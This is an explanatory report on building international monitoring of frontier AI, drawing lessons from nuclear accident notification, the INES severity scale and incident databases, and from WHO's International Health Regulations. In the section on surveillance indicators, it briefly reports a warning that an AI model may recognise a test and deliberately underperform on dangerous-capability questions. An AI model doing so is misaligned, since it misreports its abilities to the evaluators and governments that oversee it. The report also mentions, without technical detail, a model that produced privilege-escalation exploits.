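# International monitoring of frontier AI: scientific panels, incident sharing and the nuclear and health models

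## What international monitoring of AI is for

International monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means tracking the most capable AI systems across borders and sharing information between governments when one of them causes harm or nearly does. Most of the models for it come from nuclear safety and public health. States report nuclear accidents to one another through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and they report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) under a treaty, the International Health Regulations. AI has no system as settled as these. The closest thing to a common starting point is the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

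### Frontier AI and how its failures travel

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. These models learn from very large collections of text, code and images, and can hold a conversation, write software or work through a scientific problem. A task-specific system, such as a program that looks for diabetic damage in eye scans, does one thing its makers chose, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Many of the newest systems are also agents, which plan and take steps towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

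Few organisations can build frontier AI models. According to the UN Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91 per cent of these models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and production of the leading general-purpose models is even more concentrated, with American and Chinese companies developing almost all of them. A handful of firms therefore make the decisions about safeguards and release, and government experts mostly see the test results that those firms choose to share. Use is much more widespread than production, with more than a billion people talking to an AI system every week.

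A fault in a frontier model can spread faster than a radioactive plume or a virus, because developers usually run these models in a few data centres and sell access to them over the internet. A flawed update affects every customer who receives it, whatever country they are in. It could reach all of them within hours, though this is an inference from how online software works, and the actual speed would depend on how the developer staged the release.

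Attacks can spread in a similar way. The UN Panel describes a frontier model that used publicly disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, to produce reliable exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. An attacker would need an account on each machine, but the same exploit would work in Nairobi and in Oslo. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. They cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous use.

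Most governments depend on AI systems that they can neither build nor inspect. A health ministry may notice that a hospital's software has started to give bad advice, but a company on another continent holds the records that explain why. The ministry needs someone it can ask about the problem, and other ministries with the same software would want to know that it had raised the question.

### The evidence dilemma

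Governments that want to act on any of this face what the UN Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can make consequential decisions now, without enough scientific evidence, or wait for the evidence and find that the time to intervene has passed. A rule made early may target a danger that never arises, or write into law a test that the next generation of models makes useless. When it announced the report, the United Nations (2026) mentioned only the risk of waiting, that clear evidence may come too late to act on. That risk alone would favour acting quickly, but because acting early is also risky, the dilemma is a reason to gather evidence sooner.

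A government that had read only one early study from another country could be confident but mistaken about how AI affects jobs. Among the studies the UN Panel cites, one found that employment had fallen among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other workers, while another found effects close to zero in Denmark.

Delay leaves monitoring out of date, and the gap can be roughly estimated. One line of research in the same report finds that the length of the software tasks leading systems can complete, a measure of their progress, has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows roughly three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports. The United Nations University (2025) concluded that AI requires faster reporting cycles than traditional scientific panels have developed.

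Monitoring can shorten the wait, though it doesn't remove the dilemma. It also helps a government that acted early find out whether it was right. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a researcher at the same university, argues in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that nobody can tell whether an AI policy has worked unless somebody assesses the risk in a comparable way from year to year. Some early measures are easier to reverse than others. A duty to report incidents takes firms and officials some effort, but a legislature can repeal it with little loss if the feared incidents never come.

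### Five jobs under one word

People use "monitoring" to mean at least five different activities, and a proposal for one is easily mistaken for a proposal for another. The activities differ in what they produce and in the powers they require.

| Job | What it produces | Who does it | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | A periodic judgement of what researchers know and where they disagree | A scientific panel | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
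| Watching for change | Early notice of a new capability, use or kind of failure | A panel with a standing task, or an observatory | Health staff who scan the news for outbreaks |
| Receiving incident reports | A checked record of events, passed on to those who need it | A reporting system with an office in each country | States notifying WHO of an outbreak |
| Raising an alarm | A declaration that an event needs action now | An official or committee with authority to declare it | WHO's Director-General declaring an international emergency |
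| Inspecting compliance | A finding on whether a party has kept its obligations | An inspectorate with a right of access | IAEA inspectors checking stocks of nuclear material |

A scientific panel assesses evidence, and it can also watch for new developments if it has enough staff and publishes quickly enough. The UN Panel's mandate is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement, and it works only from existing research, as the Global Observatory article notes. It may also issue short briefs between its annual reports, which could allow it to report new developments sooner. This kind of mandate gives a panel no right to demand a company's logs, so it has to learn about recent events from whoever is willing to share information.

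A reporting system starts with people who saw something go wrong. It needs a form, a deadline for reporting and someone on duty at all hours to take calls. It can do its job without assessing the state of the science.

Raising the alarm is a separate job because declaring an emergency has downsides, and someone has to be responsible for the decision. Fournier-Tombs gives the example of the international system for classifying hunger, which sorts places into five levels and can trigger intervention when a place crosses a set level. A severity scale such as the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7, only informs the public how serious an event is, and its ratings don't trigger intervention.

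One organisation can do several of these jobs, as WHO does by assessing evidence, receiving notifications and declaring emergencies, but each job still has its own weakness. Fournier-Tombs expects uneven quality and late or incomplete reports where a world body relies on national authorities to assess themselves and report to it. She names WHO and the IAEA among the bodies that work this way. Late reports also delay any alarm that depends on them.

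### Safety reporting and safeguards inspection

The IAEA's role is particularly confusing because it does two of the five jobs, each for a different reason. For safety, a state that has a reactor accident tells the agency, so that neighbouring countries can protect their people and operators elsewhere can check for the same fault. For safeguards, inspectors visit nuclear sites, compare the material they find with the state's accounts, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has diverted any of it for use in a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards.

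Nuclear safety reporting assumes that the state did not want the accident and has some interest in telling others, even if embarrassment discourages it, whereas safeguards assume that a state may be cheating. Neighbouring countries downwind of an accident need to know what escaped, when and in which direction, while a safeguards inspector needs an inventory of nuclear material. "An IAEA for AI" can mean either arrangement, and the difference matters a good deal to a company or government that would have to provide access. Safety reporting is the nuclear model relevant to incident sharing.

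One reason to keep incident reporting separate from inspection in AI is that an engineer who expects a report to be used as evidence in a compliance case has a motive to write less, or to find that the event fell just short of the threshold. The objection is that, without inspection, a low number of reports could mean either that few incidents occurred or that many went unreported. The UN Panel raises a related concern about testing, that without standardised, independent assessment, assurance that a system is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Reporting alone does not remove that dependence. Outside observers can detect some unreported incidents, because harms with victims tend to reach the press, but a failure that stayed inside the company's own systems may leave no trace elsewhere.

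### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A reporting system also needs agreement on what to report. The terms in widest official use come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024) drew them up in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after surveying more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

In their terms an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

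- injury or damage to people's health, mental health included
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to one of those harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

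Suppose a hospital's AI system for suggesting drug doses has a flaw that makes it suggest ten times the right amount. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist notices the error and throws the prescription away, that is a near miss, which counts as a hazard. If an engineer finds the flaw before the hospital switches the system on, there is no near miss, but the flaw is still a hazard, because Perset and Aranda's definition includes elements of a system's design, training and operating context. A register that accepts only incidents would leave out the last two cases, from which other hospitals could learn before anyone fell ill.

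The definition of an incident is also very wide. It can include training a model on proprietary text in breach of copyright, or damage to a company's reputation. A rising count of AI incidents is therefore poor evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous in ways that would worry a foreign ministry. Perset and Aranda define narrower categories by severity within the wide one. A serious incident involves death, serious harm, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, which made the text easier to agree on, but national figures will be harder to compare as a result.

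Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions of an AI incident in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that some include potential harm, while others, such as the European Union's definition of a serious incident, cover only harm that has already happened. They also note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

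### Two kinds of surveillance

Public health has the clearest account of how a monitoring body gets its information. *Focus, vigilance, resilience*, a review of infectious disease surveillance in Europe, distinguishes two methods. In indicator-based surveillance, the body regularly collects and analyses structured data, such as weekly counts of confirmed cases. In event-based surveillance, it gathers and checks unstructured information that may point to a threat, such as a news story, a rumour or a call from a worried doctor.

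School attendance is an everyday example of an indicator. The school office counts absent pupils each morning and sends the figure to the health authority, which investigates if absence rises above a set level. *School-based surveillance of acute infectious disease in children*, a systematic review of such schemes, found that schools reported their figures daily or weekly, and that five of the studies suspected an outbreak when figures crossed a threshold.

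In event-based surveillance, a parent at the same school might hear that four children from one birthday party have a rash and tell the clinic, even though no reporting form covers it. A nurse then calls the families to find out whether it is measles or a reaction to face paint. These calls are essential because, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Event-based Surveillance* notes, such reports need verification before anyone can act on them. At European level, specialists screen public online sources for such signals several times a day.

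Both methods have counterparts in AI. Running the same test on every new model and comparing the scores is indicator-based, and collecting press reports of chatbots that gave dangerous advice is event-based. Indicators can only pick up what somebody thought to measure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents, even though the companies that owned the services had strong commercial reasons to monitor them closely.

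AI indicators also have problems that school absences do not. AI models increasingly score close to full marks on the standard tests, which then can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Measles spreads the same way whether or not anyone is counting, but the UN Panel warns that an AI model may recognise a test and perform below its real ability on questions about dangerous skills. An AI monitoring body would have to replace its indicators far more often than a health department does, and would probably have to rely more on reports of events.

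## Nuclear accident reporting after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear reporting took its present shape between 1978 and 1990. A treaty requires states to warn one another of an accident, a public scale rates the severity of events, and a restricted database lets operators and regulators read about one another's mistakes. Governments and companies built these arrangements mostly in response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, although the database began in 1978, before either accident.

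### Two accidents and the warnings before them

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor had plenty of water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had made the same mistake but noticed it in time. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Before the end of 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that a fault at one plant would become known at the others.

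Soviet engineers also had a warning before Chernobyl. In 1983, during tests at Ignalina in Lithuania, they found that lowering the control rods into the type of reactor used at Chernobyl could briefly raise its power instead of cutting it. The operating instructions at Chernobyl gave no proper warning of this effect, which contributed to the explosion of reactor 4 on 26 April 1986.

Foreign governments learned of the Chernobyl accident from radiation detectors. On the morning of 28 April, alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, where staff searched for a leak in their own reactors and found none. Wind direction and readings elsewhere in the Nordic countries pointed to the Soviet Union, which announced the accident that evening in a few sentences. By then, governments in the path of the plume had lost more than two days in which they could have told people to stay indoors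 and farmers to keep cows off fresh grass.

### The duty to notify

The IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and did so on 27 October (IAEA, *Convention sur la notification rapide d'un accident nucléaire*, French edition, 1986). It had 134 parties by the end of 2024 (IAEA, *Nuclear Safety Review 2025*, 2025).

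The treaty covers fewer accidents than its title suggests. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law) requires notification only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Its broad list of covered facilities and activities includes any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, the transport of nuclear fuel, radioactive sources in hospitals and industry, and nuclear power units on spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons.

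The border condition matters most in practice, because the treaty sets no dose or quantity that counts as significant. The state that had the accident has to judge whether its neighbours have reason to worry. Three Mile Island released very little and was far from any border, so the treaty would probably not have required a report. States may report such accidents voluntarily under Article 3.

When the duty does apply, a state must act in two steps. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that the accident does or may physically affect what has happened, when and where. It can tell those states directly or through the agency. It must then "promptly" supply whatever it knows of the following:

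- the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as anyone can establish them
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

Neither step has a deadline in hours. The state need only send the information it has at the time, so it may not delay because that information is incomplete. It must send updates as the emergency develops and answer affected states' questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable.

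Almost everything on the list helps a neighbouring country forecast a plume. The cause is included because it affects what radioactive material may cross the border, but the treaty does not require an account of who made which mistake.

The Convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. Foreign radiation detectors, like those that revealed the Chernobyl accident, are a stronger deterrent to hiding one.

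### Contact points and the relay

Each party must name a contact point that can receive warnings at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list. The agency must also be reachable at any hour, which it manages through its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna. National contact points post their notices on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies.

Once a notice arrives, the IAEA must immediately inform the treaty's parties, its own member states, any other state at risk and the relevant international organisations. It sends fuller technical information on request. This lets a country receive warnings from a single familiar source, even if it has no common language or regular contact with the country where the accident happened.

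The treaty governs only the middle of this chain. National law determines how soon a plant operator must tell its own government, and any delay at that stage also delays the warning to every country further along. Under the treaty, a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a non-party with a nuclear programme can also ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system.

### How INES turns an event into a number

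According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), experts first met to design the public scale in 1989 and completed it in 1990, drawing on scales already in use in France and Japan. The rules are in the IAEA's user's manual, *INES* (2009), which the OECD's nuclear agency, the NEA, co-sponsored. The table gives the levels and their public names, with examples adapted from the manual. For the four highest levels, it also shows the approximate release into the air in terabecquerels of iodine-131. One terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays per second.

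| Level | Public name | Release (terabecquerels) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Above about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | Explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Reactor fire at Windscale, Britain, 1957 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One death from radiation |
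| 3 | Serious incident | None set | A worker's hand badly burned by a radiation source |
| 2 | Incident | None set | Highly radioactive waste moved into a cell with its shield doors open |
| 1 | Anomaly | None set | A manager's total dose for the year goes over the legal limit |
| 0 | Below scale | None set | A fuel storage pool loses its cooling circuit but keeps ample water |

Each level represents events roughly ten times as severe as those one level below. The rater assesses an event under three headings and assigns it the highest resulting level.

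The first heading is people and the environment. For large accidents, the rater uses the amount of radioactive material released, because evacuation can keep doses low without making the accident less serious. Different substances do different amounts of harm, so the rater converts each into the equivalent quantity of iodine-131. A terabecquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and one of plutonium-239 counts as 10,000. For smaller events, the rater uses doses and the number of people who received them. An event is Level 2 if one member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts, which is several years' worth of natural background radiation. It is Level 3 if ten people do, and Level 4 if a hundred do.

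The second heading, barriers and controls, applies only at large sites such as power reactors. Without it, a reactor core could melt inside an intact containment building and the accident would rate no higher than Level 3, because nothing had reached the public.

Defence in depth covers near misses. Engineers place several independent protections between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and the rater counts how many still worked. In the shield-door case, a key system, radiation interlocks and electronic controllers all failed, so the only remaining safeguard was a work permit system that required personal dose alarms. The rater can add a level for a poor safety culture, bad procedures or a single fault that disabled several protections. An event with no actual consequences cannot rate above Level 3.

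### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl on the scale

One of the manual's worked cases closely matches Three Mile Island, although the IAEA does not name the plant and slightly altered the real cases it used. In that case, more than 10 per cent of the fuel melted. The containment held, and the largest dose anyone outside the site could have received was 0.8 millisieverts, perhaps a third of what a person receives from natural background radiation in a year.

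The Three Mile Island accident rates low for its effects on people and the environment, because the release was orders of magnitude too small for Level 4 and no dose to the public or to a worker exceeded the legal limit. For barriers and controls, Level 5 requires more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel to melt, and the accident clearly passed that threshold. The third criterion, defence in depth, can give at most Level 3, so it does not affect the rating. The accident is rated Level 5, the highest of the three results.

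Chernobyl's radioactive release is enough on its own to rate the accident at Level 7. The reactor released 1.8 million terabecquerels of iodine-131, 85,000 of caesium-137 and 10,000 of strontium-90. Caesium-137 is weighted at 40 times iodine-131 and strontium-90 at 20 times, so they add the equivalent of 3.4 million and 200,000 terabecquerels respectively. The total of 5.4 million is more than a hundred times the threshold for Level 7. If the scale continued upwards in tenfold steps, Chernobyl would be at Level 9.

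Windscale and Three Mile Island are both rated Level 5 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, but the Windscale fire released the equivalent of 1,300 to 2,300 terabecquerels of iodine-131 into the open air. People downwind of the two plants faced very different risks. The IAEA therefore warns authorities not to base emergency measures on the scale. A health ministry deciding whether to distribute iodine tablets needs the wind forecast and release estimate that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident provides for.

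### Who decides the rating

The country where the event happened rates it through a government-appointed national officer. More than 60 countries had such officers when the manual was published. Participation is voluntary, but the IAEA asks officers to share an event within 24 hours if possible when it is rated Level 2 or higher or has attracted public interest abroad. If the facts are still unclear, the officer issues a provisional rating and later explains any change, as Japan had to do when it raised its Fukushima rating in 2011.

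This means a government judges its own work. The officer may come from the regulator that licensed the plant, and a low initial rating spares both the regulator and the plant embarrassment.

The IAEA's INES manual gives numerical criteria and dozens of worked cases, which leave national officers less room to choose a convenient rating. Officers must also explain their reasoning on a form that their counterparts in other countries can read and question. The agency plays down the importance of ratings by calling INES a communication tool, attaching no legal duties to a rating, and advising against using ratings to compare countries' safety, partly because officers find it hard to distinguish Level 0 from Level 1 consistently.

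That defence is fairly convincing for the largest accidents, where foreign scientists can measure the fallout and work out the release themselves. It is weaker for smaller events, because a Level 2 rating can depend on how many safeguards inside a building still worked, and outsiders know only what the plant's operator reports. The rating procedure gives the IAEA no power to replace a national rating with its own, and a severity scale for AI that relied on national ratings would have the same weakness.

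### The Incident Reporting System

Most incidents at nuclear plants pose no danger to other countries and never make the news. The Incident Reporting System (IRS) exists for these events. The NEA set it up in 1978, OECD governments formally approved it in 1981, and the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power in 1983, according to the NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* gives 1980 as the founding year. The system became the International Reporting System for Operating Experience in 2009 but kept its initials.

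A report describes the event, analyses its cause, and sets out the corrective actions and the lessons for other plants. Authorised users in each country submit reports and distribute those they receive from elsewhere. Under OECD rules for the system, reports were normally classified as "Restricted" and had to reach the other participants within three working days. The IAEA's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience* lists intended users well beyond regulators, including utilities, plant staff, equipment makers and research bodies.

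The system is meant to collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. It also collects reports of what engineers call precursors, such as the one at Davis-Besse, which are conditions that look minor but could become serious if nobody watches them.

The lessons can be mundane. Reports from 2015 to 2017 showed that experienced maintenance workers often made up for small errors in old written procedures without thinking about it, while newer staff followed the procedures more literally, errors included. A plant manager who reads this knows to check the procedures before the experienced workers retire. Other reports described faults in replacement parts for emergency diesel generators, which power a plant when it loses its normal electricity supply.

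The system had 37 member countries in 2022, and the IAEA runs sister systems for research reactors and fuel facilities. Countries submitted only 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, or 82 a year, when the world had about 450 power reactors. An earlier digest, NEA (2000), counted 342 in the three years to June 1999. The fall of more than a quarter could mean that plants had fewer events worth reporting or that countries put less effort into reporting them, and the totals don't show which. Countries still use the system. The NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) describes a meeting where 35 participants from 23 countries and two international bodies heard more than 20 presentations on recent events.

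Some of the reports from 2015 to 2017 described events much like ones that countries had reported in earlier years. The NEA and IAEA inferred that plants had not always applied the earlier lessons. Better reporting would have helped at Three Mile Island, but reports improve safety only if plants change their equipment or procedures in response.

### Why alarm and learning run separately

Warnings and accounts of causes are hard to combine in one channel because they place opposite demands on the person writing the report. A warning has to go out within hours to everyone who may need it, and it can contain errors as long as the sender corrects them. An account of causes may take months. It has to include embarrassing details, such as a supervisor skipping a check or a supplier providing a defective part, and it is useful only if those details are accurate.

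The prospect of publication discourages candour, much as the prospect of a compliance case does, so confidentiality removes one reason to hold back. But a state that could mark its accident notifications "restricted" might withhold facts that its neighbours' citizens needed. The Early Notification Convention allows a state to supply some details in confidence but still requires it to notify the countries at risk.

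INES has a similar division within a single website. Anyone can read an event's description and rating, but only registered experts can open the technical documents. The IAEA also states that its INES service is not a formal reporting system, so a public rating cannot replace a notification or a full analysis.

The argument for separating confidential from public reporting rests more on reasoning and long practice than on measurement. Nobody can tell from 82 confidential reports a year how many would have arrived under a public system. Secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from checking whether its operators learned from a fault elsewhere. Every few years, the NEA and IAEA publish some of the lessons, grouped by theme, in a digest.

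### Peer review

The repeated events suggest that someone needs to visit plants to check whether they have acted on what they read. Operators do this for one another. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended INPO's approach across borders. A team of specialists from other companies' plants spends a few weeks at a site, watches and interviews staff, and reports to the management. WANO does not publish the findings. Visitors who run similar reactors are hard to mislead about good practice, but they also have a stake in the industry's reputation.

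States review one another more formally under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. Every few years, each party reports on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and all parties meet in Vienna to discuss the answers in groups. Industry can help prepare these reports, as INPO did for the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

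The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) on the latest meeting, held in April 2026, counts 98 parties and 5,481 written questions, 96 per cent of which were answered on time. The groups identified 164 challenges for particular countries and made 57 suggestions, although parties noted that the groups had used different methods to judge what they heard.

Thirteen parties, none of which has a nuclear power plant, submitted no report. Of the 33 that asked no questions, only Mexico operates a plant. Lapses by countries that have or are building plants deserve more attention. China filed its report late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three countries that did not respond to the questions they received. By the time of the meeting, 12 parties had published their reports on the IAEA's website. The agency was to post each of the others 90 days after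 the meeting unless the country that wrote it objected.

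## Disease surveillance and the International Health Regulations

The operators of a nuclear plant usually know within hours that something has gone wrong, but doctors treating the first patients of a new epidemic may see only a bad pneumonia, and weeks can pass before anyone connects the cases. A health reporting system therefore has to detect events as well as announce them. The current international rules, the International Health Regulations of 2005, followed the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new viral pneumonia that reached more than two dozen countries within months.

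### What SARS exposed

In November 2002, a restaurant cook in Guangdong, in southern China, died of an unidentified illness. China did not report the disease to WHO until February 2003, according to *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women*. In Hanoi, the WHO doctor Carlo Urbani examined a patient, realised that the disease was probably new and highly infectious, and warned WHO. He later died of it. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and by the end of July there were 8,422 probable SARS cases and 916 deaths.

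Writing as WHO officials, Heymann and Rodier reported in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004) that health workers had interrupted every known chain of SARS transmission within four months of the alert. They also concluded that weak surveillance in one country can endanger all the others.

China's silence about SARS over the winter of 2002–03 did not breach the Regulations then in force. The Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) notes that the 1969 version covered six diseases and that amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. Such a list leaves little room for dispute, since a laboratory can confirm whether a patient has cholera, but it can only include diseases that have already been described. Governments had called for a broader version in 1995 and were still working on it when SARS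 emerged. The old rules also relied on the affected state to report outbreaks and gave WHO no formal authority to act on information from other sources.

### ProMED and GPHIN

By then two services had shown that outbreaks often become public before a health ministry reports them. The Federation of American Scientists founded the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases (ProMED) in 1994. It collects media stories, official reports and messages from local observers, has a panel of specialists assess them, and emails the results free to anyone who subscribes. *Considerations for an Individual-Level Population Notification System for Pandemic Response* gives its number of subscribers as about 80,000. ProMED was the only free and independent service of its kind when Woodall (1999) reviewed the field in *State of Global Outbreak Reporting on the Internet*.

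Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which began in 1997, automatically searched news and sent alerts to WHO and other official users. According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, GPHIN was the first to pick up 56 per cent of the 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001 that WHO later verified. It then read mostly English sources and some French ones. The figure covers only verified outbreaks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms GPHIN raised.

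SARS is GPHIN's best-known detection, but it was an ambiguous success. On 27 November 2002 the system picked up reports of a flu-like illness in Guangdong, more than two months before China told WHO. The GPHIN article describes this as a success in which the network informed WHO and the Canadian authorities. The later history of SARS adds that nobody translated the Chinese reports. Both accounts could be true if WHO received text its staff could not read or a summary with too little detail to act on. WHO issued its global alert 15 weeks after the first reports. Acting on them required someone to read them and someone with the standing to ask Beijing whether they were true.

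GPHIN later expanded to nine languages, including Chinese, with analysts on duty around the clock, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*. The World Health Organization needed a change in the International Health Regulations to gain formal authority to ask governments about the outbreak reports it received.

### From the clinic to WHO

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the new Regulations in 2005. They took effect in June 2007 and now have 197 parties. The Assembly's regulations automatically bind every WHO member that does not reject them in time.

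The Regulations replaced the list of three diseases with a duty to assess events. An event is any appearance of disease or any occurrence that could lead to it. Disease means any condition that could significantly harm people, whatever its origin, so a chemical leak or a lost radiation source can qualify as an event. If a notification concerns the IAEA's field, WHO must pass it on to the agency immediately.

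Each step has its own actor and, in most cases, its own time limit.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice more illness or death than usual and report it | Local health staff | Immediately |
| Confirm the report and judge whether it is urgent | Regional health office | Immediately |
| Assess an urgent report | National authorities | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO | National contact point | 24 hours after the assessment |
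| Answer WHO's question about an unofficial report | State where the event may be happening | 24 hours |
| Tell WHO of a risk abroad, found through an imported or exported case, carrier animal or contaminated product | Any state | 24 hours after receiving evidence, as far as practicable |

The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only when national officials have finished their assessment, for which they have 48 hours. An urgent report that arrives at the ministry on Monday morning can therefore reach WHO on Thursday morning without missing either deadline. This is still stricter than the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which sets no limit in hours.

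After notifying WHO, a state must keep sending it any information it has on laboratory results, the source of the risk, cases and deaths, and the measures taken. The state should also report the difficulties it faces and the help it needs. When officials know too little to complete the assessment, they should still keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do.

All of this depends on clinics noticing the disease. The Regulations gave each state five years to build the necessary staff, laboratories and lines of communication, with extensions for those that needed them, but a legal deadline does not ensure that states build them. In mid-2026 Madagascar had the largest reported outbreak of mpox, a viral disease that causes fever and a rash. About 80 per cent of its tests were positive, which WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) described as a sign that surveillance was missing cases.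 A country whose surveillance misses cases can notify WHO promptly and still report far too few.

### When WHO hears it from someone else

Articles 9 and 10 of the Regulations cover the situation WHO faced over Guangdong. WHO may now use reports from any source, including newspapers, ProMED, aid workers and other governments. Its staff assess each report, then raise it with the state where the event seems to be happening, and must try to get that state's confirmation before acting on it.

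The state must then reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, within 24 hours, and send whatever public health information it has by the same deadline. A ministry that knows nothing can comply by saying so.

Under the International Health Regulations, verification means that a state gives WHO information to confirm what is happening. Unlike nuclear safeguards, it does not involve inspections. WHO can compare the state's information with other reports, offer to help with the assessment and suggest a joint visit, but it has no right to send anyone to investigate.

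WHO has some leverage if the state turns down the offer. When the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments, taking the state's views into account. Before the 2024 amendments, the text said only that WHO "may" do so, as the marked-up version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

WHO must also tell the state which reports it wants to check, and it may keep a source's identity confidential only where it can justify doing so. A hospital doctor who contacts WHO without the health ministry's approval could therefore be identified, which probably discourages some people from coming forward.

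### Who gets to know, and when

WHO first sends governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. National contact points receive it through a restricted website, the Event Information Site, so a health ministry can check its hospitals or brief its airport staff before the news is public.

What a state has told WHO through a notification or consultation has extra protection. Unless the state agrees, WHO may not make it generally available to other governments until one of these conditions applies:

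- WHO's Director-General has declared an international emergency
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for international control measures at once

WHO must consult the state before it releases any information under these rules. It may then also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. It usually notifies the public through a short online report called Disease Outbreak News.

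This protection does not extend in the same way to news stories that WHO finds. A government therefore has more control over the release of information if it reports an outbreak before a newspaper does, which gives it a modest incentive to report early. The drawback is that neighbouring countries may have to wait for details they want. The nuclear Convention instead requires the state to warn any country at risk from the start.

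### The four questions of Annex 2

Officials use WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a one-page flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, to decide which events require notification. The 2005 version sorts events into three groups.

Countries must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS. The drafters of the regulations considered any such case unusual and potentially serious.

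For some other diseases, officials must always work through the questions, because these diseases have spread quickly across borders before. They are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and diseases of special regional concern such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. One case of dengue in a country that has thousands each year will still not normally lead to a notification.

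The last group is everything else of potential international concern, including events with no known cause. SARS would have belonged here in November 2002.

For both of the groups that need assessment, officials ask the same four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

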